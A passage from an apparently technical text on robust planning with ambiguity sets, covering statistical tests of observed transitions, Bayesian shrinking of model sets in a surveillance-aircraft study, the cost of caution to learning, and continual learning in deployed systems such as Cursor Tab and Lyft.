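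Checking observed transitions usually requires some statistics. Suppose the set allows a success probability between 0.9 and 1 for dry runs, and 80 of the last 100 succeeded. Even if the probability were 0.9, so few successes would occur in only about one in 500 such batches, so the set is probably wrong. A planner who monitors 40 record types separately needs a strict threshold, because a 5 per cent threshold would produce two false alarms per check on average. No statistics are needed when a transition occurs that every kernel in the set rules out, because a single one disproves the set.

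When performance drops after wide release, going back to a smaller share of traffic helps find the cause. If performance recovers with the same mix of users, the drop probably depended on traffic volume. If it doesn't, the environment may have changed for other reasons, or it may still be reacting to the earlier traffic.

### Shrinking a set as models are ruled out

Data collected in use can also justify a smaller set. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, describe a planner for a surveillance aircraft that starts with a list of possible threat models for each location. It then repeats these steps:

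1. After each observation at a location, update the probability of each threat model there by Bayes' rule.
2. Remove the models whose probability has fallen below a threshold.
3. If one model's probability exceeds a much higher threshold, keep only that model.
4. Compute a new robust policy for the models that remain.

The guarantee holds as long as every location's set still contains the true model for that location. In the first experiment, 12 locations each had one of three threat models, and the researchers simulated 100 missions of 2,000 steps. They compared the shrinking set with a fixed set and with a planner that used only the most probable model.

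| Planner | Reward from observations | Times exposed to a threat | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Fixed set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Most probable model only | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |

The fixed set led to more exposures than the shrinking one because its planner never learned which way of observing was safest at each location. The total rewards need careful interpretation because they include a bonus for visiting neglected locations, which must account for nearly 4,000 of the shrinking set's points. The experiment was also a favourable case because the true model was always on the list, never changed, and affected the rewards but not the transitions.

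A set that only shrinks is dangerous if the environment can change. Suppose direct sends succeed with probability 0.9 under the old interface and 0.6 under the new one, and both versions are equally likely at first. After 12 successes in a row, the old version has a probability of 99.2 per cent, and a planner with a threshold of 99 per cent would discard the new one. If the supplier later switched to the new version, the planner could never restore it to the set, however many calls failed. A planner that always reserved at least 1 per cent for the new version could restore it, because four failures in a row would raise its probability from 1 to 72 per cent.

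### When caution prevents learning

A robust policy may avoid the actions that would provide the data needed to shrink the ambiguity set, as in the cautious rollout of the fast route. In the first record-keeping example, the policy always chose the dry run, so the probability range for direct sends would stay at 0.7 to 1, even if the true probability were 0.9.

The direct send becomes the better choice once its lowest plausible success probability is above about 0.76. If 45 out of 50 trial sends succeeded, a 95 per cent interval would start at about 0.78, high enough to switch the policy to direct sends. Each trial would lower the guaranteed value by 0.44. If both actions have their nominal success rates, each later direct send would gain 0.64 over a dry run.

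Choi and Li build such trials into the objective. Locations the aircraft has not observed keep their full set of threat models, and the bonus for visiting them grows with the time since the last visit. The size of the bonus determines how much risk the planner accepts for information, so the designer has to choose it as carefully as the radius. If a trial could do permanent damage, collecting data from a test account or a copy of the database is better than offering a bonus.

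### The case for continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a measurable reward after release and its environment is too complex to master in training. They give four reasons: the agent's actions change its environment, the environment also changes independently of the agent, the goals change, and situations arise that nobody foresaw. They object to domain randomization because it still assumes training can close the gap between simulation and reality. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for a fully solved problem such as checkers.

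Two of the cases are commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect the data for the next update. Continual learning reduced the number of suggestions by 21 per cent and raised the acceptance rate by 28 per cent. Lyft's matching system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

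Both systems receive feedback quickly, and their typical mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match wastes a few minutes. The figures also measure average results, so they provide no evidence about the worst case.

Continual learning also conflicts with the test procedure. The existing results apply to the old policy, but each update produces a new one, and the environment may react to it differently. Two hours are enough to rerun simulated tests but not to observe a supplier that reviews its customers once a month. One compromise is to let the agent adapt automatically within limits that the developers have already tested, such as a maximum share of requests sent by the fast route, and to repeat the full procedure before widening those limits.
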